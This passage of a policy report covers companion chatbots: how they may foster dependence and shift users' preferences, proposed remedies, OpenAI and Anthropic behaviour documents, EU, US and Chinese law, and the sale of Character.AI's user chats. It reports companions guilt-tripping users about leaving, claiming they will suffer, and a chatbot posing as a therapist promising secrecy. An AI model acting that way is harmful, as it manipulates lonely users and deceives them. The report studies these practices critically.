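Reducing relationship-seeking behaviour acts more directly on what people want. The British trial tested this properly on a research chatbot, and cooler versions produced less attachment with no detectable loss of well-being. A provider would have to be careful about how much it reduced the warmth. Attachment peaked at a medium level, so going from very warm to fairly warm could increase it.

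*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) objects to presenting chatbots as social beings at all, because personality and simulated empathy encourage people to treat them as human. The paper accepts that some evidence shows chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. A provider that turned its companion into a plain tool might also take away that relief.

There is much less evidence for encouraging users to see other people. The best hint comes from Shi and colleagues' experiments, where a short conversation with a stranger made people less inclined to choose AI next time. But the researchers arranged that conversation, and neither these experiments nor the longer trials tested whether people would contact a friend or relative because a companion suggested it.

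The most ambitious idea is to train companions on what users endorse weeks later instead of what pleases them immediately. A provider would ask users, perhaps a month after a conversation, whether they were glad to have had it, and reward the kinds of reply they still approved of. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, occurring in about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the type. But users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to others.

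Delayed endorsement would detect regret, but it would miss the invented user who by day 30 is glad of all 44 minutes, and it might even reward a companion for making her glad. A provider could improve the measure by asking people after a week away from the companion, and by including those who have quit, whose answers would otherwise be missing. A user whose standards had changed thoroughly would still approve. As far as the public record shows, delayed endorsement remains a proposal.

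### What companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how their models should behave, and both documents now address dependence. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

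OpenAI's revised Model Spec comes close to addressing the problem of a user's earlier and later selves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should instead consider how the user might see things with more information or time, raise this when appropriate, and leave the decision to her.

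OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The advice is good for a single decision like this but fits a habit less well, because someone whose chats lengthen by a minute a day never reaches a point where the model obviously needs to speak up. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dealt with companionship more directly, in a section that discouraged replies likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar overall in philosophy and practice.

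In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good and not because we feel compelled. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while also helping them find other support. The constitution also includes a test for manipulation: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

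Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* describes Character.AI's main public commitments. In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In 2026 it announced measures to direct people to help when they mention self-harm, monitor conversations more closely and let users block one another. None of these measures addresses adults whose desire for a character keeps growing.

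Of the three companies, the one that relied most on companionship made the fewest promises about user dependence, but three companies are too few to establish a pattern. These documents all describe aims, which a model may not meet. Regulators can still use them, because US consumer law treats a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

### What the law requires

Most of the laws that apply to companions deal with disclosure, children or self-harm. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

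| Measure | Status | Does it reach gradual preference change? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Applies since February 2025 | Only if it leads to significant harm |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Partly, through decisions to pay or keep using |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Partly, through addictive design |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No |
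| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | It creates no duties |
| China's measures on humanlike AI | In force since July 2026 | Yes, most directly |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies even if the provider had another objective. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

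Losing a few minutes of sleep after a companion makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye would hardly count as significant harm. Losing sleep this way every night for a year might, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time. But a regulator would have to identify both a decision and an injury, and would find neither if a man simply came to prefer his companion to his sister. A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it is unclear whether loneliness qualifies.

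The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold of harm. It forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort the economic behaviour of an average consumer, or of an average member of the group they target. The European Commission's guidance counts a decision to keep using a service as economic behaviour, so a companion's plea to stay in the app could count as distorting it. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if they don't buy. A companion's claim that it will suffer if the user leaves closely resembles this practice.

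The Commission now wants to replace the directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the proposal of 11 November would turn the old rules into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position yet. The proposal would ban traders from using dark patterns and require them to show clear prices for purchases in virtual currencies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The pricing rule would apply to all five apps in *Playing Games with My Heart*, since each sold things for its own currency.

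Users would also be able to disable addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). This would give them some control over habit-forming features, but a companion's most habit-forming feature may be its affection, which a regulator might not treat as a feature.

In the United States, California's SB 243 requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a clause that would have required reasonable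 steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use.

New York's law also requires a crisis protocol. Companies must remind users of any age, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that the companion isn't human. Legislators there defined a companion partly by its remembering users and asking unprompted questions about their emotions, so they had considered relationship-building, and they responded to it with the reminder. A reminder may correct a user's false belief that the companion will be lonely, but it does nothing for users who already know that the companion feels nothing and don't mind. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment barely weakened the sales pitch, which isn't encouraging either.

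The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they run companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner were among the seven. Their answers could reveal what providers know about users' attachment to chatbots, which outsiders can otherwise only guess, but the inquiry doesn't oblige the companies to change their products. The agency's interest has also varied. In a letter to OpenAI and Anthropic about advertising, US Senator Markey (2026) pointed out that the agency had deleted earlier warnings that companies could exploit people's emotional dependence on chatbots.

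China's rules come closest to addressing the problem explicitly. A draft published by the country's internet regulator in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. It also required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and to let users of emotional companions leave easily and without obstruction.

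A ban on designing companions to create dependence would miss dependence that nobody intended. Regulators would do better to look at effects, but these are hard to establish. Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four increasingly deep tiers: naming a product, framing, redirecting behaviour, and shaping preferences over the long term. They conclude that no framework exists for detecting, measuring or disclosing the deeper forms.

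Providers could supply some of the missing measurements. A regulator could require large providers to run randomised tests like Meta's for months instead of a week, ask users at the start and end what they want, and hand over the results. The results would show which changes in users' preferences a design had caused, though not which of those changes are acceptable.

### What happened to Character.AI's chats

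None of these companion rules settles what happens to users' private chats when a provider runs out of money. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and moved to sell or license nearly all its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The chat histories at stake come from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

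Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it the next day as the opening bidder for the app and its data. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the backer secret until the judge required it to name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, or less than two dollars for each American account. The purchase includes the brand, the apps and the AI models as well as the user data.

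Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, they argued that the company had promised users never to sell it. The company replied that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. States had asked for nine conditions on the data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract.

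The company defends the outcome in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer will keep running the app, and the information will transfer with it so that users keep their characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, so the sale isn't final.

The defence has some merit, because a user who loves a character would lose it if her chats weren't transferred to the buyer. But she has no say in who the buyer is. The buyer will know what she confided, and can change the character's manner or its price. A duty of loyalty would help her only if it also bound the buyer. The court could also let each adult choose whether to have her chats transferred or deleted.

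Deletion has limits too. Character.AI trained its models on users' conversations, and Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that a model may retain personal information after the chats are gone. Leaving out minors' accounts doesn't remove whatever the models learned from them. In two earlier cases, involving a weight-loss programme for children and a photo app, the Federal Trade Commission went further and made companies destroy models they had built with improperly obtained data.

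Jones also describes a test by consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot, posing as a therapist, promised that anything shared "stays just between you and me". A human therapist who made that promise would have to keep it even if she sold her practice.

### Would regulation take away something adults value?

Strict rules would hurt some adults. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users grieved when their companion's personality changed. A law that made every companion less warm would do the same to many more people at once. The British trial offers little guidance on how people would react to losing a warm companion they had used for years, because its participants had only just met their chatbots.

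The objection is much weaker against some remedies than against others. A clean exit takes nothing from users who want to stay, and honest prices and a say over their own chats don't make a companion any less affectionate. The objection is stronger against limits on warmth, since warmth is what many users came for. The evidence for such limits is a difference of a few points on a 100-point scale after a month, which seems too slight to justify imposing them on adults. Protecting children is easier to justify, though checking ages also means collecting more information from adults.

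It is also dangerous to let a government decide what companions should make people want. A state can shape preferences in its own favour too, and citizens can leave a state less easily than users can leave a provider. The Chinese draft that forbade providers to control users' psychology, for example, also required their training data to conform to "core socialist values".

Giving users a switch avoids that danger, but *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticises the Commission's proposal for leaving too much of the work to users. People rarely look for settings, especially for a feature they have come to love. A regulator could require the most habit-forming features to be off by default. Adults could still turn them on from a menu, but they would make that choice before becoming attached, instead of having to turn the features off afterwards.

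A provider could do something similar with time. On her first day, the invented user could set a limit of 20 minutes, which she could raise at any time with a day's notice. She would still get 44 minutes later if she kept asking for them. The limit would mainly protect her from increases she never decided on, not from a companion that had persuaded her to want more. Nobody seems to have tested this with companion AI.
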